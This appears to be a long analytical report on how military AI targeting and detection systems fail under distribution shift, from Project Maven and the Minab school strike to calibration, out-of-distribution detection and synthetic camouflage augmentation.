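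The Army's experience suggests a middle course. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. In it, soldiers recalled that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. It still worked, but they asked the developers to improve it, and the developers made the same algorithm perform better across different kinds of weather. They could do this because the soldiers noticed the decline and met regularly with engineers, in a 90-day cycle of development and testing tied to military exercises.

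### From video analysis to targeting

The Scarlet Dragon exercises turned Maven from an aid for video analysts into a system for choosing targets. The platform, called the Maven Smart System, displays data from many sources in one interface built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a workflow in which AI flags objects of interest and analysts review and validate the labels. The system can then pass a strike request through the chain of command.

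In an early trial at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Probasco later reported that the corps had matched the efficiency of the best-known American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison concerns the speed and staffing of the whole process, and is little evidence of how well the detectors would work in unfamiliar terrain.

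The most widely quoted comparison between Maven and people became public in early 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the corps did so 84 percent of the time. Vendors have since changed the models, so these figures are out of date. They are also hard to interpret, because a share of correct identifications could mean recall, precision or something else. Manson says the team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Supporters argued that the comparison was unfair because an algorithm can search areas far too large for people to cover.

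How people and software divide the work may matter as much as either score. Suppose both figures are recall and the errors are independent. If analysts look only at what Maven flags, the team finds at most 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent of the objects. If analysts also search all the images themselves, they miss an object only if Maven misses it too, and the team finds 1 − 0.40 × 0.16, or about 94 percent. Searching all the images takes a great deal of labour, which Maven was supposed to save.

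### Jungle, snow and sea

Once the algorithms worked tolerably in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines. Manson says their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. The change to a largely green background was a covariate shift, and the objects were different too, so some may have belonged to new classes.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help the defenders. The algorithms could not recognise tanks properly or find objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms also could not distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. That failure may have had more to do with the training labels than with the weather. If every example is labelled simply "tank", the training does not teach a model to distinguish a working tank from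 a wreck.

The Americans repeated the retraining loop on a larger scale. They moved satellites, collected new images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. The scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time. The corps had deployed to Europe within 48 hours of the invasion. By May, Kraus writes, it was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Those counts show heavy use but don't measure accuracy. Retraining after the first battle comes too late for the opening weeks, which might decide a war.

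The Pentagon tried to prepare earlier for a possible war with China, beginning a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. The resulting software could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But some drone boats carried only one camera, and at sea a splash on the lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship. More training images would not solve that problem, though a second camera might. Manson says accuracy was still unsatisfactory despite the enormous amount of data.

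### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven's supporters have long argued that better detection will save civilians. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghans. Maven played no part in the strike, and a team member quoted by Kraus said the ten would have lived if the military had adopted the technology sooner. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars published a study in which Shabibi looked for that benefit in Somalia. The Intercept ran it under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

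The study compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article. The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
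| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians could have changed by chance. If the strikes were independent and the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The number of strikes is still relevant to Maven, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster.

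The design cannot separate Maven's effect from other changes, and Shabibi does not claim that it can. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. The analysts at Baledogle also stopped using the first algorithms soon after the algorithms arrived, so Maven may have had very little influence during part of the "after" period.

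To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to know which strikes relied on it, and the Pentagon keeps that secret. A comparison with a theatre that had the same change of rules but no Maven would also help. The data support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the summary of its reply includes no figures.

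Better detection does not necessarily reduce harm, as a case from Syria illustrates. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he was a farm labourer on his way home with two friends, both of whom died. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal error was in what people inferred from its presence.

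### The war with Iran

In Somalia, analysts used Maven to watch live video during individual operations. The war with Iran required decisions about thousands of sites across a large country. US Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by early April the total had passed 12,000. Manson reports that the Maven Smart System supported the campaign with computer vision and large language models. According to GZERO Media (2026), the system takes in more than 179 data feeds, and language models raised the number of targets it can process per day from about 1,000 to 5,000.

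Admiral Brad Cooper, whom CSET quotes, said that people would always make the final decisions, while AI could cut processes that took hours or days down to seconds. Manson worries that the pace leaves less opportunity to check the information behind those decisions. One officer told Manson what approving the algorithm's conclusions was like: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Probasco reported that, before the war, Army leaders hoped for 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 members of a cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

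### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had earlier reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school was fewer than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

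The school building had once been inside the base. Satellite images show that a wall went up between it and the rest of the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that another wall cut off a clinic in 2022 or 2023. An analyst told Brumfiel (2026) that American planners might not have updated their list of targets. He said teams in the United States and Israel had to keep track of thousands of targets in Iran. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that anyone could have found the school on the internet.

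In June, Bloomberg reported a more specific failure, which Shafirko (2026) summarised for the Russian state broadcaster in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*. According to Bloomberg's sources, an American intelligence analyst had noticed years before the war that the site's use had changed, and had entered a note in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military selects targets, and the information never reached commanders. If this account is right, the failure was in passing on information the analyst had already recorded.

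The government has not confirmed this account. It said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, but as of June it had not admitted harming civilians. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of American cruise missile seen in video of the attack, but no US official offered evidence for this. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on pressure from Congress to publish the results, but they were still unpublished in October.

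Maven's role in the strike is the least settled question. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Both accounts can be true, since a person can approve a recommendation that is based on false information.

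"Recommended" could also mean several things. An image detector might have classified the building as military. Maven might instead have retrieved an old database entry and put it on a list, or another program might have ranked the site highly because of that entry. Only the first would be a computer vision error. The reports of an outdated record make the other two explanations more likely, but do not prove either.

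### Why retraining would not correct an outdated record

The change at Minab resembles concept shift. While the building belonged to the base, "military" was a reasonable label for an aerial image of it. After it became a separate school, the right label for much the same image was "civilian". The example does not fit exactly because the new wall also changed the image. A wall alone does not prove that a building is a school, but it was a reason to check the building's label again.

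The two errors are similar but stored differently. A detector computes its answer from each image, and retraining changes that computation. A target database returns the answer somebody entered on a particular date until somebody changes it. Developers could retrain the detector every day without altering that entry. Retraining might even spread the mistake. If developers took their labels from the outdated database, the training set would label the school as a military building, and a model that reproduced the error would be scored as correct.

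Fresh images and a better detector would not be enough either, because an office block, a barracks and a school can look alike from above. Only other evidence, such as a website or the movements of children, may show how a building is used. In Maven's video loop, an analyst's correction could reach the model within a day, but the reported correction at Minab sat for years in a tool that the targeting database could not read. Linking the tool to the database would have addressed that fault directly.

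Old records also go wrong when nobody notices a change. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the sites on a list of 5,000 change their use each year. After ten years without review, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent, will have changed at least once, which is almost 480 sites. If analysts reviewed every site once a year, on a rolling schedule, only about 25 entries would be out of date at any one time. Each entry therefore needs a date of last review, and a strike should depend on a recent one.

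Image analysis could still help with this work. A program that compares new satellite pictures with old ones might have flagged the wall at Minab and sent the site to an analyst, without deciding what the building was. Many of its alerts would concern new sheds and car parks, so people would still be needed to review them, and to make a last check before each strike. At 15 minutes per site, checking 5,000 targets a day would take 1,250 hours of work, or about 156 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

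## The Air Force missile detector that was confident and wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent. In this test, confidence was a poor guide to which images a targeting staff should recheck first when it cannot recheck them all.

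Almost everything public about the test comes from these remarks. Defense One doesn't name the program or the type of sensor, or say how many images were used. The 25 percent could be precision, recall or something else, and it is unclear whether the 90 percent is an average. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though the story calls the change a "subtle tweak". The new sensor and angle are covariate shift, while the larger number of missiles is closer to label shift. Without a separate test of each, it is impossible to tell which made the detector perform worse.

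Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such systems brittle and traces the problem to training sets with too many images from one vantage point. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, because nobody needed those angles on the battlefield. It is also harder for them to photograph more Russian and Chinese missiles than for makers of driverless cars to photograph more pedestrians.

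### Why a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar images

Most neural classifiers compute a score z_k for each class k and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Engineers usually report the highest of these probabilities as the model's confidence. This confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 gives 90 percent confidence, whether the scores are 10 and 7.8 or 3 and 0.8. The formula does not measure how much the image resembles the training data.

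Training tends to widen the right class's lead in score even after the answers are correct, because a wider lead lowers the loss. For images unlike any in the training set, the scores are extrapolations. In a linear classifier, where each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, doubling every input doubles the lead. A lead of 2.2 becomes 4.4 and the confidence rises from 90 to 98.8 percent, although the input may now be further from the training data. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces and behave in much the same way far from their training data.

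A model trained on oblique views might, for example, identify missiles by a long bright shape with a shadow on one side. From overhead, a fuel lorry could fit that pattern better than a missile, and the model would then be wrong with high confidence.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The most direct way to notice such a failure is to check some of the answers. For N answers, the formula for expected calibration error is

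ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in confidence group b, acc(b) is the share that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If every answer in the Air Force test had a confidence of 90 percent, the error was |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. The error could have been close to zero on the oblique images.

An analyst needs very few labels to find a gap that large. Suppose the analyst checks ten answers at random and raises the alarm if five or fewer are right. If the 90 percent confidence is justified, a false alarm occurs about once in 600 attempts. If the true accuracy is 25 percent, the check raises the alarm 98 percent of the time. Ten labels are easy to get on a test range, but in a war somebody has to find out what each object really was, which may take another sensor or a patrol.

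The average can also hide a gap in a rare class. If ten of 1,000 answers are about missiles and have a gap of 0.65, they add at most about 0.0065 to the average. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* reports that in network intrusion detection, too, common classes dominate the overall figures and researchers seldom check probabilities class by class or under shift.

### Temperature scaling

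Temperature scaling is a common repair for overconfidence. It divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the leads. With T = 2, the lead of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the confidence drops from 90 to 75 percent. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training. They need few images because they fit only one number. Dividing by T keeps the scores in the same order, so the model's answers stay the same.

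The method can fail after a shift because the held-back images usually come from the same conditions as the training set. A temperature fitted to oblique views corrects overconfidence on those views. If the model was already well calibrated on them, T will be about 1 and the method will change almost nothing, however wrong the model is on overhead views.

Engineers can fit a new temperature using labels from the new conditions, but this also has limits. With K classes, the highest probability is always at least 1/K, so no temperature can lower a two-class model's confidence to 25 percent. A new temperature can lower a ten-class model's confidence that far, but the model, though well calibrated, would still be wrong three times in four. Its low confidence would warn the user, but it would detect no more missiles than before.

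### Distance and energy scores for single images

Other methods need no labels from the new conditions. They estimate how much an input resembles the training data and flag it if the resemblance is too weak. The energy score uses the overall size of the scores, which the softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Scores of 10 and 7.8 give an energy of −10.1, and scores of 3 and 0.8 give −3.1, though the softmax confidence is 90 percent in both cases. Familiar images tend to produce lower energy, so the system flags any image whose energy is above a threshold. According to *ASAT* (2025), a paper on adjusting such thresholds with human feedback, energy tracks the density of the data better than softmax confidence does and is less prone to overconfidence. But energy is calculated from the same scores, so an unfamiliar image that produces a large score will still pass.

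Distance scores use the network's last internal layer, which represents each image as a list of a few hundred numbers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image lies from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of a class and works as follows:

1. Pass a set of reference images through the network and scale each list of numbers to length 1.
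2. For each reference image, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set.
3. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of these distances, such as 1 percent, lies above it.
4. Flag a new image if its own distance to the k-th nearest reference image exceeds the threshold.

The third step fixes the rate of false alarms but does not control the rate of missed shifts. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar images follow the same curve centered on 2. The system receives 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images.

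| Threshold | False alarms among 1,000 familiar images | Missed among 100 unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 159 | 16 |
| 1.64 | 50 | 36 |
| 2.33 | 10 | 63 |
| 3.00 | 1 | 84 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 2.33 is the best of the four, with 73 errors, but if a miss is ten times as bad, 1.00 is best. The usual choice, a 1 percent false alarm rate, misses nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images here, which may surprise a user who knows only the false alarm rate.

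Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores on image data. None was best across all datasets and models, though plain softmax confidence did best overall. They also point out that an unfamiliar object can share its texture or shape with a familiar one. A decoy is an extreme case because its maker wants it to resemble the familiar object.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several models from different random starting values and compare their answers. The models should agree where the training data leave little doubt, but they extrapolate differently on unfamiliar images. Suppose five models each classify an object with 90 percent confidence, three as a missile and two as a lorry. The average probability of a missile is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5, or 58 percent, far below the 90 percent confidence of each model.

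Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because five models trained on the same oblique images have the same gap in their training data and may all make the same mistake, much as two Patriot radars both reported a missile that was not there. Five models also need roughly five times the computing power of one, which a small drone may not have. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles adequate for checking a system before use and for less critical functions, but not for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

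### Statistical tests on a stream of inputs

A change of mission usually affects thousands of images, which makes it much easier to detect in a group of images than in one. At the threshold of 2.33 in the table, 100 familiar images produce about one flag and 100 unfamiliar ones about 37. A monitor that raises the alarm at six or more flags per 100 images would give a false alarm less than once in 1,000 batches and would almost never miss a complete change of conditions. These rates assume that the images are independent, and a hundred consecutive video frames of one odd lorry could set off the alarm. One unfamiliar launcher in ordinary traffic hardly changes the count, so the monitor cannot replace checks on single images.

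The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference inputs with a value of s or less on some measurement, such as brightness or packet size, and F_new(s) the same share among recent inputs. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max_s |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

For two samples of n inputs each, a gap above about 1.36 √(2/n) would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. With 100 inputs in each sample the threshold is 0.19, and with 10,000 it is 0.019. A large sample will therefore trigger an alarm for changes too small to affect the model's accuracy. Running many tests at once also causes needless alarms. Each hour, a monitor that checks 40 measurements at the 5 percent level should produce about two false alarms.

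An alternative is to monitor the model's answers. IQT Labs' *Detecting Shifts in Your Data* describes a program that continuously counts how often a model predicts each class and compares the counts with the mix in the training data. (IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.) If a model that reads handwritten digits returns 500 threes in a row, something has probably changed. The method suits label shift, but it can't distinguish a real change in what the sensor records from a change in the model's errors. It would also miss a model that mistakes lorries for missiles as often as it mistakes missiles for lorries, because the errors would cancel out in the counts.

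### RAND's study of intrusion and malware detection

Network defence is a good place to study slow shift because networks produce data constantly and attackers keep changing their methods. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), which the think tank RAND produced at the Air Force's request, examined the detection of network intrusions and the identification of malicious software. It found distribution shift in standard datasets for both tasks and concluded that the shift significantly limits what AI can do in them. How easy the shift was to detect depended on the dataset.

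They recommend a segmentation test for any AI-based security system. In a test of this kind, the evaluator splits the data by date, trains a model on one period and scores it on later ones. A random split would put examples from every month in both the training and the test set and so conceal the decline. The drop from period to period gives a decay rate, and the decay rate gives an estimate of the system's shelf life before it needs complete retraining. If accuracy starts at A₀ and shrinks by a constant proportion λ each month, it reaches the lowest acceptable level, A_min, after

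t = ln(A₀ / A_min) / λ

A model that starts at 98 percent accuracy, loses 1 percent of its accuracy each month and must stay at or above 90 percent has a shelf life of about eight and a half months (illustrative figures, not RAND's). Steier and colleagues add the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as another way to detect or confirm a shift. Monitoring is worth the effort because the decline may otherwise go unnoticed. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, models with strong initial results can miss more and more malicious programs if nobody tracks the drift.

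Steier and colleagues found that the recency of the data matters as well as their quality. If only last year's attacks are useful, developers have less data to train on, which limits how well even a newly retrained model can perform. The advice to retrain is also meant for headquarters and other large organisations with the bandwidth and computing power to update their systems regularly.

A shelf life is based on the assumption that conditions will keep changing at about the same pace. That is plausible for a permanent base whose staff and software turn over gradually. A shelf life would not have helped with the missile detector, which became unreliable as soon as the Air Force switched sensors. A network that moves with its headquarters to a new theatre may change just as abruptly, in which case a new test would be more useful to an evaluator than an expiry date.

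### Do alarms predict failure? Evidence from radar images

An alarm for unfamiliar data is most valuable if it also warns that the model is about to fail. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a paper from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an alarm does this, using synthetic aperture radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They trained 50 copies of one network, identical except for their random starting values, on 806 simulated images. The images simulated a radar view from about 15 degrees above the horizontal.

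Without further measures, such models scored only 11 to 26 percent on images from a real radar. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73 and 92 percent, presumably because it made the models less sensitive to the background. The researchers used some real radar images to choose the noise level, so the result does not come from simulation alone.

They then applied the nearest-neighbour method, with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of familiar images. The table gives the range across four models they chose to represent strong, middling and weak performance.

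| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, 13.5–17.5 degrees | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method correctly flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise. But it flagged most of the clean simulated images, which the models classified almost perfectly, and far fewer of the measured images, on which they did worse. At 30 degrees, the model with the most flags was the most accurate of the four. Across all 50 models, fewer flags correlated significantly with higher accuracy only on the measured images near the training angle, and that correlation was weak (0.36, where 1 is perfect). Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor substitute for measuring performance.

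The flags still had some use. Among the measured images near the training angle, the four models were right on 76 to 92 percent of unflagged images and 52 to 78 percent of flagged ones, so an analyst with little time would do well to check the flagged images first. But a commander could not use the number of flags to decide whether a model was fit for a new theatre.

The images from 30 degrees are the closest published parallel to Simpson's test, although the change of angle was much smaller. On the measured images near the training angle, the 50 models scored between 70 and 87 percent. At 30 degrees they scored between 10.5 and 95.6 percent, with a mean of 54. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 114 images at that angle, of two vehicle types, but all 50 models were tested on the same ones. The best and worst models must therefore have given different answers on at least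 roughly 85 percent of them. Comparing the answers of several models would probably have revealed the problem, though the paper does not test this. A developer with a single model and no images from 30 degrees could not have known whether that model would be accurate at that angle.

These data are also easier to classify than wartime data would be. The simulations copied the real vehicles in detail, and the images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees from which a radar might see a vehicle. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that an earlier method scored almost 95 percent on the same collection but 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

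Their own study, funded by the French defence ministry, set a harder task. They trained models only on simulated images, made from one ordinary 3D model per vehicle, and tested them on 3,203 measured images taken from all sides. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the choice of simulated ground had a large effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 78 percent without these reflections, 79 percent with flat ground, and 82 to 86 percent with nine kinds of rough ground. Models trained on all nine reached 86.5 percent, as good as the best single surface, and averaging five such models gave 87 percent. A force that does not know where it will fight next could therefore vary the ground in training instead of guessing which kind it will meet. However, the real vehicles seem to have stood in a single field, so the study did not test accuracy on measured images from other soils. In a further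 test on simulated images, models trained on one surface were about 3.7 percentage points less accurate on the others.

### What a system can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues note that a system may handle unfamiliar data safely. The radar results support this, so a system that shut down at every alarm would discard many correct answers. Its designers can instead let it abstain, pass the case to a person, or switch to a simpler mode.

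Abstaining means giving no answer for that input. If a wrong answer costs E, no answer costs A and the calibrated probability of being right is p, the system should answer only when (1 − p)E < A, or

p > 1 − A/E

If a wrong identification is five times as harmful as none, the detector should make one only when its confidence exceeds 80 percent. The Air Force's detector, at 90 percent, would have passed that test and still been wrong three times in four. After a shift, a confidence threshold therefore needs support from a separate alarm or fresh calibration data. In combat, if the detector abstains, a real launcher may go unreported, move and fire.

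Handing a decision to a person slows it down. In a US Air Force experiment on matching weapons to targets, AI produced a plan in 10 seconds and a human in 16 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. People still had to check the AI's plans because some were not viable, for instance because they used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Checking one image is much quicker than writing a plan, but the number of images to check can grow suddenly. If 1 percent of 10,000 daily images are flagged and each takes 30 seconds to check, an analyst needs 50 minutes. If a new viewing angle raises the flagged share to 88 percent, about the middle of the range at 30 degrees in the radar experiment, the analyst needs 73 hours. A team staffed for normal days would then have to let images wait or approve them after barely looking at them.

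Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, said at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that restricting AI to narrow uses helps because operators still have a fair idea of what the results should look like. But that intuition also comes from experience and may be weaker in a new theatre.

A fallback mode keeps part of the system working. A missile detector could go on reporting the position and size of objects without naming them, or an air-defence system could return to hand-written rules and require an operator's approval for each shot. Civilian systems often have a safe state, such as a delivery robot stopping, but a battery under missile attack has none. Its simpler mode may engage fewer targets, react later or fail to separate decoys from weapons. An enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can also cause it deliberately, with unusual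 paint or cheap decoys, shortly before an attack. Raising the alarm threshold makes this harder, but the system will then miss more objects that really are unfamiliar.

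## Synthetic images and camouflaged vehicles

An alarm for unfamiliar images works only after conditions have changed, but developers can also prepare a model in advance by making artificial pictures of the conditions they expect. The Dutch research organisation TNO tried this for camouflage on military vehicles, an example of covariate shift. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on ordinary photographs, used image-editing models to add camouflage to copies of them, and measured how much the copies helped the detector on photographs of real camouflage.

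### The test of camouflaged vehicles

The training set had 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes. For the test, the researchers collected 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from public websites, but found examples of only seven classes. Foliage covers the vehicles in 93 of the photographs and netting in 141. The other 69, which include only four classes, show multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from infrared and radar sensors as well as from the eye. Another 190 photographs show the seven classes without camouflage, for comparison.

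The test pictures are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles are usually easy to find. They are harder to tell apart, because six of the seven classes, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks and the PzH 2000 howitzer, have a similar turret, barrel, hull and tracks, and camouflage covers the details that distinguish them.

A detection counts as correct only if the detector assigns the right class and draws its box in roughly the right place. The usual measure of placement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Stein and colleagues averaged mean average precision (mAP) over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and trained each detector three times. Without treatment, mAP fell from 86.6 points on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

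### How an editing model adds camouflage

The team compared two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit 2509 from the Chinese company Alibaba and FLUX.2 Dev from the German company Black Forest Labs. Both have open weights, so an armed force can run them on its own computers without sending photographs to a supplier.

Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. To edit a photograph, the model also uses the original and a written instruction, as the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes. The photograph steers the result towards the same vehicle, pose and background, while the instruction steers it towards branches or a net. Black Forest Labs (2025) advertises that FLUX.2 preserves detail and coherence during editing, but either model may still change the vehicle.

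The researchers made 1,080 edited pictures, three for each original. Each edited picture kept its original's class label. A separate program drew a new box around the vehicle, and people corrected its mistakes. The training mixture that worked best was one quarter edited pictures and three quarters originals, with each original repeated nine times.

As a simple comparison, the team also covered 20 to 40 percent of each photograph with parallel black bars. The bars hide parts of a vehicle, as camouflage does, but look nothing like it. If the bars had worked as well as the edits, realistic camouflage would have been unnecessary.

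### Low-rank adaptation

Qwen could draw plausible branches and nets from a description alone. It did worse with multi-spectral camouflage, probably because its training pictures included very little of it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced for language models in *LoRA* (2021).

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

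W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Together, B and A have r(d + k) numbers, far fewer than the dk in W₀ because the rank r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, this is about 262,000 instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training fewer numbers takes less memory, and users can store many small adapters and swap them on one large model. An armed force could in principle keep one for each kind of camouflage.

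TNO trained three adapters, using 37 image pairs for foliage, 24 for netting and 14 for multi-spectral camouflage. No photographs of the same vehicle before and after camouflaging were available, so the team used Qwen to remove the camouflage from real photographs and picked the most plausible results by hand. The adapters learned to add the camouflage back, with the edited image as input and the real photograph as the target. None of these photographs appeared in the test set or in the detector's training set.

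### Results

The table gives mAP in points. Edited or barred pictures make up a quarter of the training images, except in the last row.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With FLUX.2 edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
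| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits, half of all images | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Qwen's edits raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Overall, they recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage. They did not lower the score on uncamouflaged vehicles, which matters to a force that may have to return to its earlier mission.

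The black bars improved results by 5.8 points overall, so much of the benefit probably comes from practice with partly hidden vehicles. Adding bars to Qwen's edits gave no further improvement. For foliage, though, the bars improved results by only 4.5 points, while Qwen's edits improved them by more than four times as much. This is strong evidence that a realistic appearance helped.

With multi-spectral camouflage, edits from unmodified Qwen made the detector worse. Edits from a fine-tuned Qwen improved it by 4.4 points over the original detector when half the images were edited. This gain is much less certain than the one for foliage because it depends on 69 photographs of four classes, scores varied by a few points between training runs, and black bars in the same proportion of images reached 77.3. The detector with the best multi-spectral score was five points worse on camouflage overall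 than the one with unmodified Qwen edits, so no single detector achieved all three gains.

Another weakness is that the researchers chose to edit a quarter of the images because that share gave the best results on the camouflaged test photographs, which a force preparing for an unseen enemy would not have. With Qwen edits, the detector's overall score was 61.5 when half the images were edited and 63.8 when three quarters were, so a wrong guess would have lost about half the gain. With edited images alone, it scored 54.9, below the untreated detector. FLUX.2 edits alone gave 30.0 overall and only 28.4 on vehicles without camouflage, apparently because the detector had learned to rely on traces of editing that real photographs lack.

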